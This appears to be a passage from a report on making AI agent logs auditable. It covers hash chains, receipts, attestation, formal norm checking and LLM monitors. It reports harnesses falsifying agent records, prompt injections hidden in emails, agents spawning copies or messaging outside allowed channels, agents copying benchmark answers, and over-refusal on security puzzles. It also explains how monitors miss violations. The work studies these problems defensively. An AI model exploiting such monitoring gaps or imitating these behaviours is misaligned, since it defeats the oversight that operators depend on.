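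The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine and includes a function that returns this hash for storage elsewhere. The invoice firm could send it to its external auditor every hour. If someone changed the approval time of invoice 4471 at 11:20, the log would no longer match the hash that the auditor received at 11:00. A change at 10:40 would go undetected, because the auditor would not yet have a hash covering the 10:31 entry. Sending the hash more often leaves less time for such changes, but it doesn't help against someone who has taken over the logging machine and writes false new entries.

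A firm that wants to discard the text of most runs after 30 days can still chain its log entries. It can store the text separately and include only the text's hash in the chained entry, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases old content this way but keeps the rows, and it adds an entry recording the deletion.

### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one entry in a chain, an outsider needs all the entries up to the next hash that somebody else holds. A supplier who wants proof that the log contains its payment would have to see other suppliers' payments too. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left.

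```
           root
         /      \
       AB        CD
      /  \      /  \
     A    B    C    D
```

Suppose entry C records the supplier's payment and the supplier already has the root. The firm gives the supplier entry C, the hash of D and the hash AB. The supplier hashes C, combines that with the hash of D to get CD, combines CD with AB, and compares the result with the root. If they match, C is in the log, and the supplier has not seen the other three entries. With 10,000 entries, the proof needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a 3 KB proof is enough for a log of 80 million events.

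A transparency log is a Merkle tree that anyone can inspect and that only grows. The design follows Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and one might issue a certificate for a bank's website to a fraudster. The certificates go into a public log, so the bank can look for any it didn't request. The log's operator can also prove that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. In some logs, independent witnesses also sign the root, which makes it hard for the operator to replace the root unnoticed.

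The cryptography is old. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies it to agent runs, traces the hash chain to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping documents. The systems of 2026 mostly add measurements of the overhead and a format for recording agents' actions.

The firm still has to choose who holds the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several options, including a transparency log, a time-stamping service and a public blockchain. They built the blockchain version, but recommend it only for organisations that have not agreed on a neutral third party. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They estimate that recording one root per 100 events on a blockchain would cost 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and 6,885 dollars on the main Ethereum network. The invoice firm can email the root to its existing auditor,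 so it does not need a blockchain.

### Signatures and storage that agents cannot change

A digital signature shows which key someone used to approve a text. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the firm's logging server signs every entry and the agents can't read the server's private key, no agent can forge an entry. An administrator who controls the server can still forge entries, or rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

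*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses a related method to detect false claims by the language model. The software that runs the agent carries out each tool call and issues a receipt, authenticated with a secret key that the model can't access. If the model reports a search that never took place, there is no receipt for it. The method protects the operator from false claims by the model, but gives others no protection against a dishonest operator.

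The firm should also store the log where its agents can't change it. Cloud providers offer write-once storage, in which nobody can overwrite or delete a file before a set date. If the firm keeps a copy of the log there, under an account its agents can't use, even an agent that can run any command on its own machine can't remove entries from that copy, though it can still stop new entries from reaching it.

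### Comparing independent records

None of the techniques so far reveals an action that the software never logged. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends documents by email. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes every check. The log contains three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway, which handles all external email, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

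Comparing two records in both directions is called reconciliation. In the invoice firm, every instance receives its own credential, a secret with which it identifies itself to the payment gateway. One evening the coordinator's log lists 10,000 starts, but the gateway has seen 10,012 different credentials. Twelve starts need explaining. An investigator looks up each of the twelve in the records of the service that issues credentials:

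- Five instances started just before midnight and are in the previous day's log.
- Workers requested four of the credentials for copies of themselves, which breaks N3.
- Two start entries got lost when the logging server restarted.
- One credential came from a machine on which the firm runs no agents.

Only the last of these suggests an attack. The five midnight cases will recur every day, so the firm should match starts across two days. Otherwise, people will soon stop checking the difference.

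The firm also has to compare the identifiers, not only the totals. Suppose three logged workers had stopped at unreadable scans and never contacted the gateway. If the totals were still 10,000 starts and 10,012 credentials, fifteen credentials would have no start entry and three starts would have no credential. In the worst case, the two kinds of mismatch are equal in number, and the totals agree even though both records have gaps.

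Reconciliation covers only actions recorded in both places. A worker that calls the model provider from its own script, without contacting the payment gateway, would not appear among the 10,012 credentials. To find it, the firm could compare its log with the provider's record of model calls. For payments, the firm has the bank statement, which is better evidence because nobody at the firm can edit it.

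Zhao points out that such comparisons can disprove compliance more easily than they can prove it. One payment of 7,200 euros without an earlier approval is enough to refute the claim that N1 always held, provided the approval records are complete. To support the claim, the firm needs an independent record that would have shown any payment that broke the norm. If the approval records for one hour are lost, nobody can tell whether that hour's large payments complied, so a monitor that can only answer "complied" or "violated" will get these cases wrong.

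### A test of what agents' own records are worth

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the software that runs an agent and writes its record. In a further test, they gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its own record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply by the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed the check all 28 times because the harness falsified the record before computing the hashes.

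They also kept a second record outside the harness of every exchange with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program compared the two records in both directions and found all 28 falsehoods. In a stricter test, they fixed the rules of comparison before the runs. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also correctly reported gaps in 15 of those unaltered records. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

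Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect altered records. One language model flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Another caught 85% of the altered records but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, judging by majority, caught 37% of the altered records.

The tests covered five harnesses and coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may be lower for agents that work for days. The second record is also trustworthy only if whoever keeps it is. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every call matched exactly. The invoice firm could run the same check if its provider stores the calls and lets customers retrieve them.

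### Copilot's missing audit entries

In 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files, sometimes read a file without recording this in the customer's audit log. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed the problem on 4 July while testing a product that relied on the log. Since he found it by accident, ordinary users had probably caused missing entries too.

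In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman writes that he reported the fault to Microsoft at once and that Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the fault "important", one level below "critical". It did not give the fault a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track vulnerabilities, saying that the fix would install itself and customers had nothing to do. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to tell customers about the fault. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same fault a year earlier.

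Most of this rests on Korman's word, and his employer sells security products, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* adds "reportedly" to the main claims. His objection to the silence still seems right, because the fix made later entries reliable but did not restore the missing ones. A company that consulted its log for June 2025 would not have known that entries might be missing.

A hash chain over the audit log would not have helped, since nobody had altered an entry. A second record of the same reads might have helped, but Korman explains that when Copilot reads a file for a user, the log by design shows a Copilot interaction instead of the usual entry for opening a file. So when the Copilot entry was missing, customers seem to have had no second record to compare the log with.

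### Whether an entry was true

If the agent's own software wrote a log entry, the best way to check it is often against a record kept by whoever received the agent's request. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system called Sello that creates such records. When an agent calls a service, the service writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the answer. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and puts it in a public transparency log. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the service's key, so neither can forge a receipt.

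If the invoice firm's bank used Sello, a receipt for invoice 4519 would prove that the bank received an instruction to pay 3,100 euros and show how it responded, but it would not prove that the invoice was genuine. The bank could also collude with whoever runs the agent to issue a false receipt, and an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. A log operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would still pass every check. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

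The other approach, called remote attestation, is to prove which logging program was running. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's administrator can't change. When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of its code. On request, the processor signs a report containing this hash, using a key that the manufacturer or cloud provider vouches for. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program.

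In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used it to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. The report also contained a hash of the question and the answer. They changed the filter's code ten times and the report and the answer 100 times each, and the check failed every time, as it should. But the filter recognised only 54% of the unsafe texts in their test, so proof that it ran is weak evidence that an answer was safe.

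An attested logging program has similar limits. The firm could prove that an unmodified program wrote the log, which would rule out a program built to write 10:03 instead of 10:31, but it could not prove that the program received correct information. Dai and colleagues built such a case, using a small program that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. Their copy of the model's traffic contained the same false result. They discovered the change only because they had also recorded the exit code, the number the test program itself returns to report success or failure.

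Attestation can help with missing entries if every payment has to go through the attested program, which Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest as future work. An outsider would then not have to trust that the operator left logging on. Keys could still be stolen, and payments could still bypass the program. The outsider also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes.

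An agent's configuration can be checked in much the same way. If someone has replaced the model behind the label "worker-23", a log entry with that name is false, and the run goes into the wrong baseline. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) compares the model, one fixed tool and the instructions with approved versions before the agent acts. In the paper's simulation, this check stopped every attempt to replace the model. Without it, every attempt succeeded, because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. The simulation did the comparison inside a single program, without signed reports from hardware, so it tests whether the idea works more than whether it would withstand a determined operator.

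### What the checks cost

| Source | What it adds | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle tree and blockchain record | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log |
| Nguyen and Husain | Checks of identity, configuration and permissions | About 174 microseconds per request |
| Figuera | Signed receipts | 0.45 milliseconds to create, 0.28 to check, 467 bytes |
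| Dai and colleagues | Second record outside the harness | 2.78 times the size of the agent's record |
| Jin and colleagues | Attested safety filter | 25–38% more delay, about 0.1 seconds per report, 18.5 times the hourly price of the machine |

The times in the first three rows are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each answer from its model. If the invoice firm writes ten entries per run, or 100,000 a day, the method in the first row takes about five seconds of computing a day. These figures leave out some of the overhead of real use. Figuera measured receipts with a simulated log on one laptop, without sending anything over a network, and Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic events.

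Attestation is more expensive, partly because the isolated area needs a larger machine. In the test by Jin and colleagues, the price rose from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour, which is still only about 140 dollars a month. The time per report also depends on the hardware, and *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for attesting a processor and a graphics chip together. The firm could avoid most of the delay by putting only the logging program in the isolated area and requesting one report each time the program starts.

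For the invoice firm, the hourly hash and the daily comparison with the bank and the payment gateway give the most benefit for the effort, since they need little more than a short script and someone to investigate the differences. Attestation becomes worthwhile if a customer or regulator has reason to distrust the firm itself. Comparing logs between companies is harder. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no standard format for this is in broad use yet, so the firm and its supplier would first have to agree on details such as what to call an invoice number.

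## Writing norms that a machine can check

Suppose a worker pays an unapproved invoice for 8,000 euros in two transfers of 4,000 each. Even with a complete and accurate log, two people at the firm could disagree about whether this breaks N1. One might read "a payment over 5,000 euros" as a single transfer, and the other as the total paid on one invoice. A program needs a single reading, so whoever writes the norm has to choose one in advance.

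### The parts of a norm

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) defines a norm by four parts: a condition, something obligatory or forbidden, a deadline and a sanction. The norm comes into force when the condition holds and stays in force until the agent obeys or breaks it, even if the condition stops holding. An agent breaks an obligation if it has not done what the norm requires by the deadline, and breaks a prohibition if it does the forbidden thing before the deadline. In the invoice firm, the sanction for a violation would be a lower score.

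This format has no field for who is bound by a norm, so the firm has to add one. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues argue in *Regulated MAS* that when software agents merely represent people, the rules apply to the people. For example, a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing normally bears the consequences if the filing breaks the rules. For each norm, the invoice firm therefore needs to name both the instance whose entries the monitor checks and the accountable person, recorded in the instantiation event, who answers for what the monitor finds.

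| | Binds | In force from | Forbids | Until | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Any instance that can pay | Arrival of an invoice | A transfer of over 5,000 euros for that invoice | A person approves the invoice | Such a transfer with no earlier approval of the same invoice |
| N2 | Any instance that can pay | Its start | Paying into an account that is not the supplier's in the register | Its end | A payment whose account differs from the register at that moment |
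| N3 | Workers | Their start | Starting an agent | Their end | A start entry with a worker as parent |
| N4 | Workers | Their start | Exchanging messages with anyone but the coordinator | Their end | A coordination event between a worker and any other instance |

N1 is a prohibition that ends when the approval arrives, although it sounds like an obligation to get approval. The firm has no use for the approval of an invoice that nobody pays. The table also resolves two ambiguities in the original wording. N1 now applies to each transfer separately, so the two payments of 4,000 euros are allowed. N4 now covers every coordination event, including delegations, so the workers on invoice 4519 broke it four times rather than twice.

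### N1 as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. In its past-time form, N1 looks like this:

```
□ ∀i ∀a ( ( pay(i, a) ∧ a > 5000 ) → ◆ approved(i) )
```

- □ means "at every moment of the trace".
- ∀i ∀a means "for every invoice i and every amount a".
- pay(i, a) is true at the moment when an instance transfers the amount a for invoice i.
- ∧ means "and".
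- → means "implies". An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false.
- ◆ means "now or at some earlier moment".
- approved(i) is true at the moment when a person approves invoice i.

To check a trace, a program goes through the entries in order and evaluates the part in brackets at each one. Invoice 4602, for 6,400 euros, gives a compliant trace:

| Time | Entry | Payment over 5,000? | Approved by now? | Implication |
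|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:02 | Worker starts | No | No | True |
| 13:10 | Approval | No | Yes | True |
| 13:15 | Payment of 6,400 euros | Yes | Yes | True |

Invoice 4471 gives a violating one:

| Time | Entry | Payment over 5,000? | Approved by now? | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Worker starts | No | No | True |
| 10:04 | Payment of 7,200 euros | Yes | No | False |
| 10:31 | Approval | No | Yes | True |

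Because □ requires the implication to be true at every moment, the row for 10:04 alone makes the whole formula false, and the approval at 10:31 cannot change that. To check this, the program needs to store only one yes-or-no flag per invoice, which it sets when the approval arrives and looks up when a payment does.

Writing the formula also exposes details that are easy to miss in conversation. Since ◆ includes the present moment, an approval with the same time stamp as the payment counts. Approvals also never expire under this formula. Metric temporal logic can put a time limit on ◆. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* with a rule that an agent may export data only if it received consent within the last 24 hours. Their checker passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. They wrote these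 logs themselves, so the test shows that the notation can express such a rule, but not how often agents break it.

Plain past-time logic cannot add up amounts, so it would not be enough if the firm wanted N1 to cover the total paid on an invoice. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the same limit for rates over a rolling window and recommends richer logics or languages that can calculate.

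### What a finite log can refute

A monitor can detect a violation of a prohibition from a single log entry. If an obligation has a deadline, the monitor has to wait until the deadline has passed. But no log can establish that someone has violated a duty to do something "eventually". Suppose the firm requires its workers to pay every approved invoice eventually, and one invoice has been unpaid since March. If the log ends on 31 December, a payment on 1 January would still satisfy the norm. Extending the log by a year, or by ten, doesn't help, because the payment could still come after it ends.

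| Norm | Can a finite log refute it? | Can a finite log confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No large payment before approval | Yes, with one payment | Only for runs that have ended |
| Payment within 30 days of approval | Yes, once 30 days have passed without a payment | Yes, for each invoice paid in time |
| Payment at some point after approval | No | Yes, for each invoice already paid |

While a run continues, a monitor may have to return "inconclusive" until the trace shows whether the agent has met or broken the norm, as Dastani and colleagues describe. If the norm says only that an invoice must be paid eventually, the result for an unpaid invoice would stay inconclusive forever, so the firm has to add a deadline. Any deadline is somewhat arbitrary, and a payment one day late may do no harm, but without a deadline the monitor could never report a violation.

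A gap in the log can make a monitor miss a violation or report one that never happened. For example, if the approval entry for a large payment is lost, a monitor that treats the log as complete will report a breach of N1.

### Norms that the log cannot settle

A norm can be checked only if the log holds the events it names. Suppose the firm records the coordinator's channel and no other messages. On invoice 4519, w2 handed its results to w3 at 11:17:05, which broke N4. Now imagine a second run in which one worker reads all forty pages itself and writes to nobody but the coordinator. The message log looks the same in both cases:

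| Run | What happened | Messages in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 4519 | c1 delegates to w1; four messages between workers | c1 delegates to w1 |
| Imagined run | c1 delegates to w1; no messages between workers | c1 delegates to w1 |

Any program that checks only this log must give both runs the same verdict, so a verdict of "complied" or "violated" will be wrong for one of them. In practice the firm would probably get a report of zero violations every day, because every message on the coordinator's channel has the coordinator at one end and therefore complies with N4.

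Alechina and colleagues define this generally by grouping together all the traces that a monitor cannot distinguish. The monitor reports a violation if every trace in the group breaks the norm, compliance if every trace obeys it, and "undefined" if the group contains both. In their example, cars on a road with a limit of 60 mph drive at 60, 70 or 80, and a camera detects only whether a car exceeds 70. The camera reports a violation for a car at 80. It cannot distinguish a car at 60, which obeys the limit, from one at 70, which breaks it, so the result for both is "undefined" and the camera never reports compliance.

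The best remedy is usually to record more, which for N4 means also logging the channels between workers. If that is impossible, a monitor can sometimes infer the missing events from those it has, as Criado and Such did with the robots in the unfilmed corridors. The remaining option is to replace the norm with one that the monitor can decide. Alechina and colleagues point out that motorway police do this whenever they choose their equipment. With a few accurate cameras, they effectively ban speeding only near cameras, while many cheap, inaccurate ones cover more of the road but require a different speed threshold.

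A substitute can be weaker or stricter than the original. Suppose the approval system records only the date of each approval, without the time. The monitor can no longer decide N1 if payment and approval fall on the same day. The weaker substitute requires an approval no later than the day of the payment. The stricter one requires an approval on an earlier day. If the firm makes 200 payments over 5,000 euros a day, the results might be:

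| Approval | Payments | Breaks N1? | Weaker norm | Stricter norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On an earlier day | 120 | No | Passes | Passes |
| Same day, before payment | 50 | No | Passes | Flags |
| Same day, after payment | 20 | Yes | Passes | Flags |
| On a later day or never | 10 | Yes | Flags | Flags |

The weaker norm raises no false alarms but misses 20 of the 30 violations, including any like invoice 4471. The stricter norm catches all 30 but raises 50 false alarms. Alechina and colleagues developed a procedure that constructs a substitute norm from what the monitor can observe, and they aim for the one that leaves the fewest violations undetected. The choice depends on whether the invoice firm would rather have somebody check 50 proper payments a day or let 20 improper ones through. Adding the time to the approval record is better than either option.

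For N4, the weaker substitute would be useless, since no message on the coordinator's channel can break it. A stricter substitute could forbid two workers from having access to the same folder at the same time. The monitor could check this from the permissions in the start entries, but it would also flag workers who share a folder and never leave each other a note.

*Selective norm monitoring* notes that nobody can modify a norm to suit the monitor if it comes from a law or a contract. If the firm's insurer demands approval before payment, the firm can still use the weaker norm to find some violations, but it can't tell the insurer that the other payments complied. It should also keep the original N1 in the workers' instructions, because the weaker version would allow a worker to pay in the morning and wait for the approval in the afternoon.

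### Rule checkers for language model agents

Since 2025, researchers have built such checkers for agents based on language models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For N1, the trigger would be a call to the payment tool, and the check would be whether the amount exceeds 5,000 euros and the approval is missing. The response could be to stop the run, ask a person, carry out some other action, or have the language model reconsider. The rules run before the action takes effect, so AgentSpec can block violations as well as detect them.

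Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files, and wrote rules for each category. The category results add up to 422 attempts to run code, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. This is lower than the paper's headline figure, which is that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw in question, and leaving them out seems fair. The rules missed 22 of 25 programs in the category on side channels, where a program gives away secrets indirectly, for example through its running time. When the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, they judged 58 to be harmless.

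The results for household robots look better. The agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category without the rules and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 59% to 54%. In all eight traffic scenarios tested, the rules kept a self-driving car within the law. But the rules were written for these known hazards, so the tests provide little evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of.

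Checking a rule adds little time to a run. Evaluating one took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the robot, whose runs averaged 10 seconds. If a rule calls for asking a person, the run has to wait for the answer, which takes far longer than the check.

An AgentSpec rule mostly looks at the action the agent is about to take. Later systems put more emphasis on the order of events:

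- *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates constraints into logical formulas and applies them while the model is generating its next action. It reports 100% conformance and no harm on several benchmarks. Such a result is only as good as the constraints, because an agent can conform perfectly to a rule that forgot something.
- *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one language both to score finished traces and to enforce rules during a run. Its opening example has two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both give the same correct answer, but one of them never looked anything up. A test of the answers would treat the runs as equal, while a check of the traces tells them apart.
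- TemporalGuard, which *SoK* describes, applies past-time rules to conversations by first turning each message into simple statements that are true or false.

Kekatos and colleagues ran the closest test of a norm like N1. They checked recorded runs from existing benchmarks against five rules, each of which requires earlier approval for a kind of risky action, such as paying, deleting or sending data out. One benchmark, AgentDojo, contains attacks that hide instructions in an email or document the agent reads. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%. In 52% of the successful attacks, the first flag came before the last harmful step, typically one tool call earlier. But the rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. At that rate, the invoice firm would get about 2,900 false alarms a day.

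A rule that payments need an earlier approval flags every payment in AgentDojo, because none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. Better logging could not have fixed this, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent has to ask before it changes a customer's data, 52.5% of the 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the change. The invoice firm is better placed than AgentDojo to use this rule, provided that it connects its approval system to the log.

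Kekatos and colleagues then tried a rule resembling N2 on the banking tasks. The rule flags a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data.

| Rule for transfers | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Needs a known recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |

This model had only 25 harmless banking runs, so 24% means six runs. Across 700 harmless runs by different models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. The narrower rule depends on an accurate history, so an attacker who can write into the trace can make a stranger look like a known recipient.

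The checking software was reliable. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same rules on 483 attack chains from another benchmark, STAC, using several checkers, one of which had a mathematically verified algorithm, and all of them flagged the same 347. The mistakes came from an earlier step, in which a script decided which tool calls count as an approval or a payment. The script looked for parts of words, so "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched unrelated tools for the chat program Slack. Before this and a similar mistake were corrected, the detection rate on AgentDojo was 61.6%. A firm should therefore test the step that turns log entries into terms like "approved" at least as carefully as the rules that use those terms.

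### Norms that resist a formula

A serious objection is that the norms people care about most can't be written this way. A firm that hires a financial adviser wants the adviser to act in the client's interest, but a log can't directly record whether the adviser did. That depends on the client's plans, the alternatives and facts that may not be known for years. The same goes for "be honest with suppliers" or "use common sense".

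Some evidence supports the objection. Kekatos and colleagues also applied their five rules to R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the sequence of actions looks ordinary and the harm comes from what a text means, as with bad advice, misinformation or leaked private information.

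Turning a vague norm into a rule can also produce an absurd rule. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had a language model write AgentSpec rules from short guidelines. One guideline prohibited pouring liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results. The model turned it into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water the plants.

A vague norm often includes some requirements that a machine can check. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a university norm that lecturers must send students proper feedback by a deadline. A program can't easily tell whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message went out in time, contains a grade, and has a minimum amount of text on each part of the assignment. For a financial adviser, the checkable requirements might include staying within the client's risk limit, disclosing commissions, and not selling a product the client has refused in writing.

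This reply seems right as long as nobody mistakes the core for the whole norm. A breach of the core is nearly always a breach of the norm, but meeting the core doesn't guarantee meeting the norm, since a lecturer can reach the minimum length with three paragraphs of platitudes. The risk grows if the firm selects or rewrites its agents based on their scores on the checks, because it may end up with agents that are good at meeting the minimum.

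Suppose a new supplier sends the invoice firm a bill of 4,900 euros for "consulting" that nobody at the firm ordered. The supplier was added to the register last week, and the worker pays the right account without starting an agent or writing to another worker. The run satisfies all four norms, but a person or a language model that read all of it might flag the amount, the vague description and the new entry in the register.

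## Having a model review whole runs

People can't read 10,000 traces a day, so the firm has to leave most of the search for cases like the 4,900 euros for "consulting" to a language model. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, such as a search for certain words or a language model with a page of instructions.

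### What the monitor receives and returns

The firm gives the monitor the norms, the worker's task, the trace and, if available, the worker's written reasoning between steps. The norms can include rules that would be hard to express as a formula, such as "Pay only for what the firm has ordered". The monitor needs the task because the same action may be right for one invoice and wrong for another. For example, two payments to one supplier look suspicious unless the invoice is payable as a deposit and a balance.

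For the consulting invoice, the monitor might return the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The supplier is new, the invoice describes no result, and the trace contains no order |
| Cited entries | Register lookup at 14:06:12; payment at 14:07:40 |
| Norm | Pay only for what the firm has ordered |
| Verdict | Possible violation |
| Severity | Moderate |

Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for the explanation before the verdict, because this improves the reasoning and exposes misunderstandings of the instructions. Scanners sometimes report things that the log doesn't contain. The cited entries help catch these errors, because a short program can check, for example, whether there was a payment at 14:07:40. Scanners also sometimes carry on with the agent's task instead of judging the run, so the invoice firm has good reason not to give the monitor a payment tool.

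### Why a correct result is not enough

Reading whole traces costs money, and a firm could instead check only whether the right supplier received the right sum. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against doing the same in benchmarks, which usually record only whether an agent passed or failed. Shortcuts and faulty tasks can distort the score, the benchmark may differ from the real work, and an agent that passes may have taken a harmful step along the way. In one example of a shortcut, some web agents found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers.

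Their main example is the airline part of τ-bench, in which agents must follow a policy document when answering simulated customers. They had two language models examine the logs of failed runs, then checked each of the 50 tasks by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these 25 tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents.

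Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost always fail would have had about the same effect, since the two averages imply a success rate of only 1.6% on the removed ones. The result therefore depends on whether those tasks really were faulty, which the scores alone could not settle. A team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them the same. The comparison also shows how the language models did, with the manual check by Kirgis and colleagues as the standard:

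| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 | Sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team at Amazon | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

The models missed very few flawed tasks but also flagged many sound ones, so they are suited to a first screening that people then check. The figures may somewhat overstate how well the models did, because Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after seeing the models' results.

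The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that "a win is a win" by arguing that how an agent reached a correct result matters, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere and a shortcut may stop working when conditions change slightly. The same applies at the invoice firm. A worker that pays the right account by copying the number from the invoice, without consulting the register, will pay the wrong one if somebody sends a forged invoice.

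### Building a scanner in seven steps

Dubois and colleagues set out the work in this order:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Collect the logs in a database and deal with incomplete runs.
3. Read some of the logs.
4. Turn the general question into one about signals that a log can contain.
5. Build the scanner and refine it on a few runs.
6. Compare its results with human labels.
7. Use the results to flag runs or to study patterns.

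In one example, researchers investigated agents that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 computer security puzzles. They read the low-scoring runs and found that several agents had declined key steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models word their refusals in many ways. The researchers therefore gave a language model four categories for classifying the runs: no refusal, partial refusal, avoiding the task without saying so, and persistent refusal. The model read each run to the end, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

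On 400 runs with human labels, the scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged cases that are real), and a perfect score is 1. The paper names the scanner's model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced these results.

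The result is probably close to a best case, because refusals are easy to recognise and a single researcher wrote the labels. After looking at the scanner's mistakes, Dubois and colleagues also widened one category to include agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, then retested the scanner on the same runs. The invoice firm should set some labelled runs aside until it has finished changing the instructions. It should also repeat the test whenever it replaces the monitor's model, because the new model may interpret the instructions differently.

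The labelled runs have to include some that the scanner did not flag, so that the firm can find out what it misses. Ruling out even a low rate of missed violations takes a lot of reading. Suppose the firm reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs and finds no violations. If 1% of all unflagged runs were violations, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The firm can be fairly confident that the share is below 1%, but a share just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 missed violations a day.

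### Measuring agreement with people

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, uses GPT-6.1 Sol as its judge. To test the judge, people graded a sample of the same decisions without seeing its verdicts. They reached a consensus on 278 of them:

| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 186 | 12 |
| Judge: fail | 16 | 64 |

The judge and the people agreed on 250 decisions, or 89.9%. The judge passed 71% of the decisions and the people passed 73%, so two graders answering at random in these proportions would agree on 0.71 × 0.73 + 0.29 × 0.27, or about 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.75.

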